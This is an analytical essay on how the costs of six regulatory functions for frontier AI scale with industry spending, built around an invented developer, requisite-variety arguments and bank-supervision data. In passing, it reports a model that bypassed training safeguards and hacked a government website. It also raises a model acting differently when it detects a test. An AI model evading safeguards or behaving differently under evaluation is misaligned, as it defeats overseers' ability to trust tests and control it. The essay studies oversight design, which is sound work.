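# Which regulatory functions must match industry spending, and which stay cheap

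## The six functions and the spending gap

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Oversight of frontier AI is the work public bodies do to make these companies follow rules on safety and security. The companies spend billions of dollars a year on compute, which is the chips and processing needed to train and run models, while the public bodies that oversee them have budgets in the tens of millions.

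Oversight consists of several different jobs, and there is no reason to assume that they all cost the same or that each costs more when the industry spends more. Governments may still need to spend on something like the industry's scale before they can oversee it, as many people infer from this gap.

### Six jobs, one company

The six regulatory functions are rulemaking, standard-setting, review of what a firm submits, on-site inspection, continuous monitoring and independent research. An invented company, Larch Systems, helps show how they differ. It owns two data centres, one beside a hydroelectric dam and one in a desert, and wants to release a new model, Larch 4, in the spring.

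Rulemaking means deciding what developers must do. The legislature in Larch's country, or an agency acting for it, bans the release of any model that gives an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon, and requires companies to declare every large training run before it starts. Officials draft the rules, consult on them and argue about how much risk the public should bear. They do this without examining Larch 4, because the rules don't depend on it.

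The rule leaves open what counts as serious help and who counts as untrained. Standard-setting turns the requirement into a measurement. A committee of engineers and biologists decides which tasks go into the test, how many attempts the model gets and whether the testers switch off its safeguards first. Setting the pass mark overlaps with rulemaking, because a committee that picks the score is in effect also deciding how much danger to allow.

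Larch then runs the test and hands over a safety report, the raw results and a supervised connection to the model. Anything a firm hands over for judgement is a submitted artifact, including the model itself. Review means judging these artifacts. Reviewers check whether the results support the report's conclusion, and they may rerun some of the tests. They can find a weak argument or a number that fails to reproduce, but they have no way to find a training run that Larch left out of its submission.

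Inspectors check a firm's claims in person. Two of them drive to the desert site with Larch's declaration, check the number of chip racks against it, choose a week of computing logs for an engineer to open, and ask the night shift who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Unlike in a review, where the firm assembles the evidence, the inspectors choose what to examine. But inspections are temporary, and these inspectors leave on Thursday.

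Monitoring runs day and night. Meters on the power supply and software that records each large computing job send readings to the agency from both sites, and somebody has to be awake to act on an alarm. A recent incident shows why the gaps between inspections matter. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. A safety report written for the model's release would have come too late to stop the hack, and an inspection could have stopped it only if it fell on the right day.

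Independent research produces knowledge that the firm has not supplied and may not have. Suppose the agency's scientists wonder whether Larch 4 behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested. Larch never looked into this, and no standard covers it, so the scientists have to design an experiment, find the compute for it and interpret the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government directorate, did research of this kind when it compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of leading closed models. It found that two recent open models trailed the closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A single developer's safety report would not normally contain such a comparison. The same scientists may do both review, such as rerunning Larch's test, and research, such as devising a test for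 a danger that Larch overlooked.

Now suppose Larch cheats by training a second, undeclared model in the desert for eleven weeks. The rule makes this unlawful, and the standard sets the counting method that classifies the run as large. The reviewers see no problems in Larch's file. The inspectors catch Larch if they arrive during the eleven weeks, or later if the logs survive. The monitoring staff see the power readings climb on the first night, provided nobody has tampered with the meters. The researchers probably notice nothing unless Larch releases the model. A hundred extra reviewers would not help detect the run, so a single total for "the oversight budget" leaves out a good deal about what the overseer can detect.

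### What the developers spend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express reported from the amended prospectus that the company's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the nine months to 30 September 2026, compared with the same months of 2025. That implies an increase from about $4.4 billion to about $18.8 billion. Two other reports together give a similar total. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the bill at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year, and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* puts it at $9.9 billion for the third quarter.

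The money goes on cloud provider fees, data centre costs, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Tom's Hardware estimated that in the first half of 2026 at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, paid for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, while $2.38 billion paid for serving customers. The split is approximate because Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost.

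Some of the growth in spending also reflects higher prices. The Tribune reported that Anthropic told investors $5 billion of its third-quarter computing capacity came through short-term commitments, which cost much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. A developer that pays more for the same chips doesn't create more for an overseer to examine.

Anthropic has signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The Tribune put the part due before December 2030 at about $447.5 billion, an average of more than $100 billion a year. The share sale will cover only a small part of these commitments. Anthropic (2026) priced 956 million new shares at $83 each, or roughly $79 billion before costs.

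The largest technology companies spend far more still. After the third-quarter results, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up their 2026 plans for capital spending, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Amazon planned $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gave the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft from the companies' own statements.

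Adding this total to Anthropic's bill could count the same data centre twice, as Amazon's investment and as Anthropic's expense, because Anthropic rents much of its capacity from Amazon and Google. The total also includes things that have little to do with frontier models, such as Amazon's warehouses, so it is best read as an upper limit on what these four companies put into AI infrastructure this year.

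"Industry growth" is also ambiguous. In the year to September 2026, Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170%, to roughly 5,300, and its revenue grew by about 1,200%, according to figures that Financial Express reported. Its nine-month compute bill grew by 329%. Anyone who wants an overseer's budget to keep up with the industry has to specify which measure to use. To hold its budget at a constant fraction of Anthropic's compute bill, an overseer would have had to more than quadruple that budget in a year.

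### What the overseers have

AISI tests the most powerful models before their release and does its own research. An opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, calls it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world and reports an annual budget of about £66 million and a grant of £240 million in 2025; the American counterpart gets $10 million a year. The two British figures probably overlap. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the £240 million as AISI's part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan, and Highways Magazine dates that settlement to 2026-27 through 2029-30. Over those four years, £240 million is £60 million a year, close to the column's budget figure.

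Professional Security's *Budget comments* records that the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 Budget. The effect on AISI's annual budget depends on how fast it spends the money. Spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027-28 to 2029-30, it would add £40 million a year and bring the annual budget to a little over £100 million.

AISI is also only part of the British effort. The same Budget put £40 million into a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. This work sounds closer to inspection and emergency response than to anything AISI does now. A fair count of British spending on AI oversight would include at least part of the £40 million.

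The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, so it has legal powers over developers that AISI lacks. Because its running costs are part of the Commission's budget, its size is easier to judge by headcount. When the Commission set up the Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, while Anthropic alone employs nearly forty times as many people. Some of the planned staff were for units working on robotics and innovation policy rather than enforcement.

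The same rough comparison works for money. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate AISI's £66 million is about $89 million. The multiples below depend heavily on which industry figure is used.

| Industry spending, at a yearly rate | Amount | Multiple of AISI's £66 million |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use (first half of 2026, doubled) | at least $11.9 billion | about 130 |
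| All of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure (nine months, scaled to twelve) | $25 billion | about 280 |
| All of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure (third quarter, times four) | $40 billion | about 450 |
| Capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 | $720–740 billion | about 8,200 |

The familiar claim that industry outspends its overseers thousands of times over holds when AISI is compared with the four technology giants together, but one developer's compute bill is hundreds of times AISI's spending. The extra £120 million, spread over three years, would cut each multiple by nearly two fifths, but Anthropic's growth at its recent pace would undo that within months.

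### The claim in dispute

The claim under test is that effective overseers need resources comparable to those of the firms they oversee. The case for it is roughly as follows. A developer understands its model because it has spent billions building, probing and running it. An overseer with a small staff and little compute has to rely on what the developer tells it, and cannot tell whether that account is careful or flattering. Because the developer's spending multiplies from year to year, an overseer that understood the last generation of models may not understand the next.

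In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used part of this reasoning. He argued that as AI becomes more powerful, Britain must have the capabilities to protect its people, which means "staying ahead of emerging threats". Taken literally, staying ahead of threats from frontier models would seem to require a budget close to a frontier AI developer's. Narayan did not ask for that much, and the package he was defending is far smaller.

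The opposing claim is that most public regulators have never had resources comparable to those of the firms they oversee. They rely on legal powers instead. A food inspector can make a restaurant open its kitchen, and the official who approves a bridge can make the builder produce the drawings and pay for the load test. On this view, the multiple of 8,200 reflects the size of the industry and is little evidence of whether anyone has it under control. The column in Mint leans towards this view without arguing for it, presenting AISI, at £66 million a year, as the watchdog that American technology executives say they want.

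Both claims need qualification. Regulators have always been poor, but that does not show that they did their jobs well, and underfunded agencies that missed disasters are precedents too. The demand for comparable resources is vague until someone specifies which of the developer's activities the overseer has to match. It would make little sense to require the people who write the rule on biological weapons to spend as much as Larch spends on chips.

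How much an overseer must spend seems to depend largely on whether someone inside the firm already has the knowledge it needs. Larch's engineers know about the undeclared run in the desert, so a legal right to logs, premises and staff may let the overseer learn about it cheaply. But if nobody at Larch has found out whether Larch 4 behaves differently under test, no legal power can extract the answer, and someone has to pay for the experiment.

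## What resource parity means and what drives a regulator's costs

People who say that an overseer has to keep up with AI developers may mean any of four things. One is resource parity, where the overseer spends as much on a function as the firms spend on the matching activity. Another is proportional scaling, where the overseer may spend far less than the firms as long as the ratio of its spending to theirs never falls. A milder claim is that the overseer's costs rise more slowly than the industry grows. Finally, some functions may have a fixed cost, however large the industry gets.

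Spending elasticity provides a common measure for comparing these claims. It is the percentage by which a function's cost must rise to maintain the quality of its work when industry spending rises by one per cent. When industry spending grows by a large factor, the function's cost is multiplied by that factor raised to the power of the elasticity. The table applies this to an invented industry whose spending grows tenfold.

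| Claim | Overseer's budget when industry spends $20 billion | Budget when industry spends $200 billion | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending | $20 billion | $200 billion | 1 |
| Constant share (0.25%) | $50 million | $500 million | 1 |
| Slower growth (one example) | $50 million | $158 million | 0.5 |
| Fixed cost | $50 million | $50 million | 0 |

A regulator that matches its industry's spending and one that spends a constant 0.25% of that amount have the same elasticity, because both budgets grow in proportion to the industry's spending, though the first is 400 times as large. The usual rebuttal, that regulators have never been as rich as the firms they oversee, therefore counts only against equal spending. An agency that has always spent 0.25% as much as its industry might still need that share after the industry has grown tenfold.

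The elasticity could also be above 1. If an overseer had to study how every pair of AI systems in use interacts, ten times as many systems would mean about a hundred times as many pairs to study.

### Budget, pay, compute and information

Parity can also refer to several different resources, and an overseer could match a developer in one but not another. An agency that hired a hundred people at Anthropic's average pay would match the company's pay per employee with a total wage bill about 2% as large. Rerunning a developer's test takes only enough compute to run a finished model on the test questions, whereas training a comparable model from scratch could take roughly the developer's own budget.

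Of the resources a regulator needs, information depends least on money. With compelled access (a legal right to use a firm's models, computers, records or staff), an agency that owns no chips may learn nearly as much about a training run as the firm does.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a small measurement of how information affects a checker, in this case an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output). The paper's score for the feedback loop was −0.120 when the judge saw none of the constraints in an instruction, +0.042 when it saw 63% of them, and +0.048 when it saw them all. About 96% of the improvement therefore came from the first 63% of the constraints. Grading text is very different from overseeing a company, so I wouldn't apply these percentages to regulators, but the example shows that more information can turn a checker from harmful to slightly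 useful.

### A formula for the cost

A simple formula describes what a function costs in a year:

C = F + (u₁ × n₁) + (u₂ × n₂) + …

F is the fixed cost, such as the legal team and office an agency needs even if it oversees a single firm. Each n is a cost driver, a quantity that the workload grows with, such as the number of firms, submissions or sites. Each u is the unit cost of handling one more of them.

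Suppose an agency oversees five developers with ten data centres between them. It has fixed costs of $10 million and spends $4 million on each firm and $2 million on each site. Industry spending then rises tenfold, while the number of firms stays the same and the number of sites doubles.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Industry spending | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| Fixed cost | $10 million | $10 million |
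| Firms | 5 × $4 million = $20 million | 5 × $4 million = $20 million |
| Sites | 10 × $2 million = $20 million | 20 × $2 million = $40 million |
| Agency's total cost | $50 million | $70 million |

The agency's cost rises by 40% while industry spending rises by 900%, so the average elasticity of the agency's cost with respect to industry spending is log 1.4 ÷ log 10, or about 0.15. The agency's cost falls from 0.25% to 0.035% of industry spending, with no loss in the quality of its work.

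The weak point of this example is the cost per site, because each site now holds five times as much spending and may take longer to inspect. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) used the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors to estimate that a bank 10% larger needs only 6% more supervisory resources, an elasticity of 0.6. If the same held for data centres, the cost per site would rise by a factor of 5 to the power 0.6, or about 2.6. The site bill would then be $105 million and the total $135 million, for an elasticity of 0.43. A data centre isn't a bank, so the 0.6 is only a placeholder, but the result depends heavily on how inspection costs grow with the size of a site, which the simple version leaves out.

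Elasticities estimated from past budgets can overstate how much supervision has to grow with the banks. In the banking study, the hours that supervisors actually spent rose in proportion to bank size, despite economies of scale. Eisenbach and colleagues attribute this to preferences: supervisors care much more about distress at a large bank, which could bring others down, so they use the time saved through scale to watch it more closely.

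Earlier estimates from the New York Fed differ. Its slides put the elasticity of the hours themselves at 0.62 for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, explains this as 62% more hours for a bank twice the size, although an elasticity of 0.62 gives about 54%. In the same regression, a bank with the worst risk rating received about 3.6 times the hours of an equally large bank with the best rating.

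An agency can also keep its costs flat by doing worse work, so the definition of elasticity holds quality constant. In the 2021 study, doubling supervisory hours at a bank cut the chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 5.3%. The study also estimates that bank distress would have been about 10% lower during and just after the 2007–09 crisis if the Federal Reserve had entered it with its 2014 staffing, which suggests that it had too few supervisors before the crisis.

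The fixed cost F gives countries some reason to pool oversight, since several could share one legal team or laboratory. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper, credits a large central supervisor with economies of scale and scope. It also lists less specialised staff and greater distance from the banks as possible drawbacks. Pooling may therefore lower F but raise some of the unit costs.

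Finally, a small item can grow to make up most of the budget. Suppose the agency in the table also does $10 million of research, whose cost rises in proportion to industry spending. When the industry grows tenfold, the agency's total cost rises from $60 million to $170 million. If the industry grows tenfold again and the number of sites doubles again, the total reaches $1.11 billion, and research has grown from a sixth of the budget to nine tenths. If even one function has an elasticity of 1, the agency's total budget will eventually grow almost in proportion to industry spending. So it makes little sense to ask for the elasticity of "oversight" as a whole.

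### The argument for parity

The informal case for parity is that a poor overseer can't understand what a rich developer is doing. A more careful version borrows from cybernetics, the study of regulation and control in machines and living things:

1. To control a system, a regulator must distinguish as many states as the system can take.
2. A developer's spending multiplies the states that its systems can take.
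3. Distinguishing more states costs more money, roughly in proportion.

If all three are true, a regulator's spending has to grow in proportion to the developer's. Concluding that the two must spend equal amounts would require a further premise, that distinguishing a state costs as much as creating it.

The first premise comes from the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" is the number of distinct states something can take. Ashby explained the law with a game for two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). D picks a row from a table of letters, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where the two cross is the outcome.

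| | Column α | Column β | Column γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | b | a | c |
| Row 2 | a | c | b |
| Row 3 | c | b | a |

R can get the outcome *a* every time, by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. Now give D nine rows and leave R with three columns, in a table where no letter appears twice in the same column. To keep getting the same letter R has to change column for every new row, and after three rows there are no columns left to change to. So R cannot hold the outcomes to fewer than three different letters. In general the number of different outcomes is at least the number of D's moves divided by the number of R's moves. If V stands for variety measured in logarithms, then:

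V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator)

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the physical example of a heating system too weak to warm a room during a blizzard. The paper also distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, and only the latter counts towards the law of requisite variety. An agency that has the legal power to halt a training run but would never dare to use it therefore has less variety than its statute suggests.

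The other support for the first premise is a theorem from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Conant and Ashby considered a regulator whose actions, together with the states of a system, produce outcomes. They counted regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. Suppose the regulator sometimes responds to the same state with different actions, and these lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the outcomes less varied, so the best regulator doesn't mix actions in this way. Conant and Ashby thus proved that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping from the system's states to its own actions, with one action for each state.

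Applied to AI, the title seems to imply that an overseer needs its own working model of a frontier developer, which sounds expensive.

### Must the regulator match the variety of the industry?

The theorem supports this premise much less than its title suggests. A mapping can send many states to the same action, as when a thermostat switches on the heating at many different cold temperatures. A blog post on the *good regulator theorem* (2021) reduces the result to the claim that states needing different actions must get different actions, which it calls "almost trivial". *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* goes further and rejects as false the abstract's claim that making a model is necessary.

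The theorem's definition of success is also a problem. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *fixing the good regulator theorem* objected that Conant and Ashby begin with "good" outcomes and then switch to low-entropy ones. By that measure, a regulator would be perfect if every model release ended in the same disaster. Ruffini (2025), who is sympathetic to the general idea, notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that the theorem has been proved only in limited settings.

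The law of requisite variety is better supported because it is a fact about tables. But it sets a minimum for a regulator that wants one exact outcome, which overseers rarely do. Ashby defined successful regulation as keeping the outcome within a set of acceptable states. Suppose a system faces 1,024 possible disturbances. A regulator that insists on a single outcome may need 1,024 responses. If 512 of the outcomes are acceptable, the minimum falls to two. The biological weapons rule in the Larch example also accepts many outcomes. Larch 4 can write an endless variety of poems, tax returns and computer games, but the reviewer needs only two responses, to allow the release or to block it.

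Ashby applied his law to politics and concluded that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to only one man-power. That may well be right if control means deciding everything that happens in a country. A government agency aims to control far less, and can let a company decide most of what it does.

It can also make the company do some of the regulating. Ashby extended his law to systems that absorb some of the variety themselves. If a system turns k different disturbances into the same outcome on its own, the minimum variety the regulator needs falls by the logarithm of k. When the law requires Larch to filter dangerous requests, guard its weights and log its training runs, Larch's own staff handle thousands of events that the agency never hears about.

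A page titled *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls the same idea buffering and uses it as an objection to the law. Its example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. I think this shows a limit of the simple version of the law rather than refuting the law, since Ashby's extended version allows for buffering.

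The weakness of delegation is that Larch may not do what it was told. The agency no longer has to tell one dangerous request from another, but it does have to tell a working filter from one that Larch switched off to save money, and it may have to do so often. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies Ashby's law to fleets of AI agents that choose their own path through a task. It argues that a one-off audit is the wrong class of tool if it is the only oversight, because the audit acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper describes this as an application of the law, not a proof.

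Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, is more sceptical and finds such applications to human institutions "more art than science". That seems fair to me, because nobody has counted the states of an AI company, and where one state ends and the next begins depends on what the counter cares about.

The first premise holds only in a narrower form. An overseer must be able to tell apart the situations that require it to respond differently, including those in which the firm's own controls have failed.

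### Does spending multiply the states?

Some industry spending clearly doesn't add to a regulator's costs, such as the premium that Anthropic paid for short-term computing capacity. Even real growth may only add more of the same kinds of activity. Ashby warned against blaming size for the difficulty of regulating large systems. The difficulty comes from the variety of the disturbances, which tends to grow with size because a system with more parts has more places where something can go wrong.

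Repetition is the clearest example of a task growing larger without growing harder. Ashby imagined a water bath exposed each minute to one of three disturbances: a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object dropped into it. Over 400 minutes there are 3 to the power 400 possible sequences, far more than anyone could list. A simple machine with three responses can handle them all because it only has to respond correctly to each disturbance as it arrives. A second hall of chips identical to the first may be similar, since inspectors need more hours for it but not a new method.

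Variety is measured on a logarithmic scale, in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. If tenfold spending gives a system ten times as many possible states, its variety rises by only 3.3 bits. But if the spending adds parts that can each go wrong independently, variety rises in proportion to the number of parts. Ten sites that can each be compliant or not have ten bits of variety between them, and a hundred such sites have a hundred bits.

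So the premise is most plausible where spending produces independent activity, such as a fleet of agents working on unrelated tasks, or new capabilities. New capabilities are harder to oversee, because a model that can suddenly do something no earlier model could do may create a situation for which the regulator has no response. How often spending has this effect is an empirical question, and I don't see how cybernetics could settle it.

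### Does telling states apart cost money?

It does, but the cost needn't rise in proportion to the number of states. In Ashby's example, someone searches the visible universe for one atom out of about 10⁷³. Testing a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number wouldn't fit across the page. If the searcher could ask each second which half of the remaining universe holds the atom, the search would take just over four minutes.

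A regulator can sometimes search by repeatedly halving the group of suspects. Suppose one of 1,024 computing halls is running an undeclared job, and the regulator can compare the electricity going into any group of halls with the declared total for that group. It can find the hall in ten comparisons. If the industry doubled the number of halls, the regulator would need one more.

This method works only when one cheap test can check a whole group. No single measurement shows whether a given half of all possible prompts contains one that gets Larch 4 to explain how to make a pathogen. The cost of searching for such a prompt may grow in proportion to the number of prompts, or the agency may need a theory of why the model behaves as it does, which would require research.

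The timing of information also affects what a given budget can achieve. Conant and Ashby distinguished regulators that react to errors from those that sense the cause. A cow's brain triggers heat production once its blood has cooled, but the nerves in its skin usually detect cold air first, so the body responds before the blood temperature drops. Regulation that relies on error can never be perfect, because some error has to occur before it can act. An overseer that learns of a dangerous training run from the damage has this limit, while one that sees the computing logs might prevent the damage, perhaps without a bigger staff.

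The general argument for parity is therefore weak, though this doesn't show that oversight is cheap. The premises look weak for a function that handles repeated events with few responses, but rather strong for one that has to discover new dangers and has no cheap way to narrow the search.

### Checking and producing

The opposing argument is that an overseer only has to check what the developer has made, which costs less than making it. It's easy to find cases where checking is easier. To find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, you could try dividing it by each prime number in turn, and you would succeed on the twenty-fourth attempt, with 89. If someone hands you 89 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer. Similarly, a mathematical proof may take years to find, but once its author has written out every step in a formal language, a computer can check each step without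 any insight into why the proof works.

Accounts that must balance are a more everyday example. Suppose Larch bought 100,000 chips and reports 60,000 at the dam, 38,000 in the desert and 1,500 scrapped. An auditor who knows nothing about AI can see that 500 are missing. The sum would be no harder if Larch had ten times as many chips.

The auditor does need a total that Larch doesn't control. If Larch leaves 500 chips out of both its purchase records and its site records, its books still balance, and only the seller's records would reveal the gap. Balancing the books is therefore a cheap way to check that Larch's figures are consistent, but it tests whether they are honest only if at least one figure comes from someone else.

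Even if checking work costs less than producing it, a regulator's spending may still have to grow in proportion to the industry's. Suppose that checking a piece of work always costs 1% of producing it. When spending on production grows tenfold, so does spending on checking. The overseer spends much less than the firm, but the elasticity of its spending is still 1. Spending on checking can grow less than proportionally only if the cost of checking grows more slowly than the cost of producing. Factoring meets this condition, because multiplying the factors to check an answer takes less computation than finding them, and the gap widens as the numbers get longer. Safety reports that somebody has to read one at a time may not meet it.

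In other cases checking is expensive, such as when a regulator has to show that something is absent. If one prompt gets Larch 4 to give serious help with a biological weapon, that proves the model can do it, but after a thousand prompts fail, the next one might still work. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of twenty words. That is more than the number of atoms in Ashby's search, and a regulator can't search them by ruling out half at a time. Most of what the public wants to know about a model is also that something is absent, for example that it won't help a terrorist, that it won't deceive its users, or that there is no second model in the desert.

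Inspectors can sometimes use what they observe to rule something out. If a building has no power supply, nobody is training a model in it, so an inspector needn't search the rooms. There are several such shortcuts for a physical activity like training, but few for a model's behaviour, because people don't understand its inner workings well enough to rule behaviours out.

Checking also fails when the work is beyond the checker's skill. A weak chess player can confirm that a move is legal, but not that it is good. An official reading Larch's argument that its new model is safe may be in the same position. The official might see that the writing is clear and the figures add up, but miss that the argument lacks an experiment a specialist would have known to ask for. Such a checker has to trust the author or acquire something close to the author's expertise. This difficulty led American planners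 in 1946 to argue that atomic inspectors must also be developers.

One remedy is a rule that requires Larch to state each assumption separately, supply the raw data and give reviewers a model they can test themselves. This makes the argument easier to check and puts the cost of preparing it on Larch, but it doesn't help with an assumption that neither side has thought of.

Another remedy is to ignore the reasoning and test the result, as an engineer might load a bridge with lorries. This works when failure is visible and the test resembles real use. It is much less reassuring for a model that may behave differently when it detects a test.

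### Questions for each function

One way to find what drives the cost of each of the six functions is to imagine that a single quantity doubles while everything else stays the same, and ask whether the staff would have twice as much work. Doubling the number of developers would probably double the number of safety reports to review. The reviewers' workload would not change if chip prices doubled, but any research that needs its own compute would cost more.

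The next question is whether the driver rises with industry spending. Spending can grow through higher prices, more of the same activity, or new kinds of activity, and these may affect the same driver by very different amounts. A function could have an elasticity near zero for years while firms build bigger versions of familiar systems, and a much higher one in the year they build something unfamiliar.

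The formula gives the total cost of a function, but the law can make industry pay part of it. In the worked example, if fees cover everything the agency spends on firms and sites, the industry's bill rises from $40 million to $60 million, which is 0.03% of its spending by then, and the public still pays $10 million. A law can also require firms to do the work themselves, by running the tests or installing the meters, which keeps the cost out of the agency's budget.

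Fees suit some regulatory functions better than others. Inspectors can probably stay independent if Larch pays a fixed charge for each site inspection and has no say in who carries it out. But if Larch commissions the research into its own model and chooses the researchers, the research is another company submission that someone still has to check.

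## Writing rules and setting technical standards

Rules and standards apply to every developer at once, so they don't cost more to produce merely because the industry is spending more. For example, if Larch Systems doubled its spending on chips, officials who had already banned models that help people make biological weapons wouldn't need to write a new rule. The committee that designed the test for such models might have more work, but only if the extra chips gave the company's model, Larch 4, an ability that the test doesn't cover.

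Regulators need legal authority to write a rule, and a well-drafted rule can last for decades. They also need engineers to set technical standards and to rewrite the tests whenever the technology changes too much for the old ones to work.

### What a major rule costs

*Federal Rulemaking*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the common sequence American agencies follow to write a rule. Officials first gather evidence of a problem and present options to their managers. They then draft the rule and an explanatory preamble, and start the analyses the law requires, including an estimate of costs and benefits for the largest rules. The agency publishes the draft, invites public comments, revises the text and publishes a final version. A White House office also checks many drafts. It reviewed 12 of the 16 rules GAO studied, and 10 of those changed during the review. Firms may challenge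 a rule in court, so officials also need a record that will satisfy a judge.

The 16 rules took about four years on average, and one took nearly 14. The agencies could tell GAO little about how many hours their staff had worked on each rule.

Impact analysis is the step with the best cost figures. Johnson and Muehlmann (1997), in *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, gathered the costs of 85 analyses for the Congressional Budget Office. The average analysis cost about $570,000 in 1995 dollars and used 2.2 years of staff time, though half cost less than about $270,000. Agencies that regularly hired contractors spent about two thirds of the money on them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis* values a year of its staff's time at $238,000 in 2024. At that rate, 2.2 staff-years cost about $520,000, and if contractors again took two thirds of the total, the analysis would cost roughly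 $1.6 million.

The costs ranged from $14,000 to $6.1 million, and the reasons for that range probably matter more for AI than the average. The most expensive analysis concerned the clean-up of more than 5,000 hazardous-waste facilities. Each had its own contamination problem, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studied about 80 of them in depth. The road safety agency already kept a database of accidents and could run crash tests with dummies, and its median analysis cost only $57,000. Rules on frontier AI look more like the waste clean-up case, because nobody has decades of AI accident records to draw on.

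Public attention can also raise the cost of writing a rule. After a series of accidents involving small commuter planes, the Federal Aviation Administration put 10 of its 12 analysts on a single rule for a year. The analysis cost about $960,000, although the rule would cost society only about $21 million in its most expensive year.

Officials told Johnson and Muehlmann that they may work harder on rules that impose larger costs, partly so that the rules withstand a challenge in court. Industry spending can therefore raise the cost of rulemaking, since a rule that might delay a model worth billions will attract more lawyers and longer comments than one that delays a cheap product. The commuter plane example suggests that industry spending and rulemaking costs are only loosely related.

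The State of Minnesota's *Estimated Rulemaking Costs* puts the whole process for a major rule at about $310,000. This is a rough planning figure rather than a record of actual spending, and it assumes a rule of more than 50 pages that is controversial enough to need a public hearing. The estimate includes 3,120 hours for staff who know the subject, 3,120 for staff who write rules, and 86 for legal review. At the NRC's hourly rate of $158, the two large items would cost nearly $1 million.

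These figures omit some of the scientific work behind a rule, but even if a rule on frontier AI took ten staff-years, it would cost about $2.4 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure roughly every half hour.

An agency that writes many rules can still spend a lot on them. The EPA told Congress in 1995 that it spent about $120 million a year on risk assessments and cost-benefit analyses, and that 690 of its staff worked on them. But the number of rules depends heavily on politics. American agencies issued 79 major rules in 2025, down from 168 the year before, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *GAO database on rules and major rules*. Spending across industry did not collapse at the same time. The institute campaigns against regulation, but its counts come from GAO's records.

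### Small secretariats and borrowed experts

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency in Montréal, sets the standards for international flights. ICAO's *Budget of the Organization 2026–2027–2028* (2025) provides 376.6 million Canadian dollars over three years and 566.5 staff positions. The world's airlines take in about a trillion US dollars a year, so ICAO's annual budget is a little under 0.01 per cent of their revenue.

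Standard-setting accounts for only part of that budget. About C$32 million over the three years goes to two programmes that audit how well states oversee safety and security, and this work is closer to inspection. ICAO's figures for single topics give a better idea of how much money a standard-setter needs. Its programme on drones, air taxis and other new kinds of aircraft gets C$6.8 million over the same period, and aviation cybersecurity gets C$1.2 million.

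ICAO also relies on staff and premises that it doesn't pay for. The lent staff are worth about C$10 million a year, which amounts to some 54 people at ICAO's average cost of about C$185,000 per staff position. Host countries provide premises worth another C$28 million. The staff figure probably leaves out many of the engineers who attend ICAO's technical panels while a government or company pays their salaries.

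The Basel Committee sets international standards for banks. Its *Organisation and governance* lists 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, all of them central banks or bank supervisors. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, provides the secretariat. The secretariat passes information between members, keeps the records and supports the committee's groups. According to the committee's charter, experts from the member institutions make up the working groups that do the technical work. The committee's four main groups have eight co-chairs, seven from central banks or supervisory authorities and one representing an association of supervisors.

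Banks worldwide hold well over $100 trillion in assets, but the Basel Committee doesn't need a larger secretariat each time that total rises. Its 45 members pay most of the cost of its work, and they employ bank specialists anyway because they supervise banks. Each jurisdiction also pays to turn the standards into its own law.

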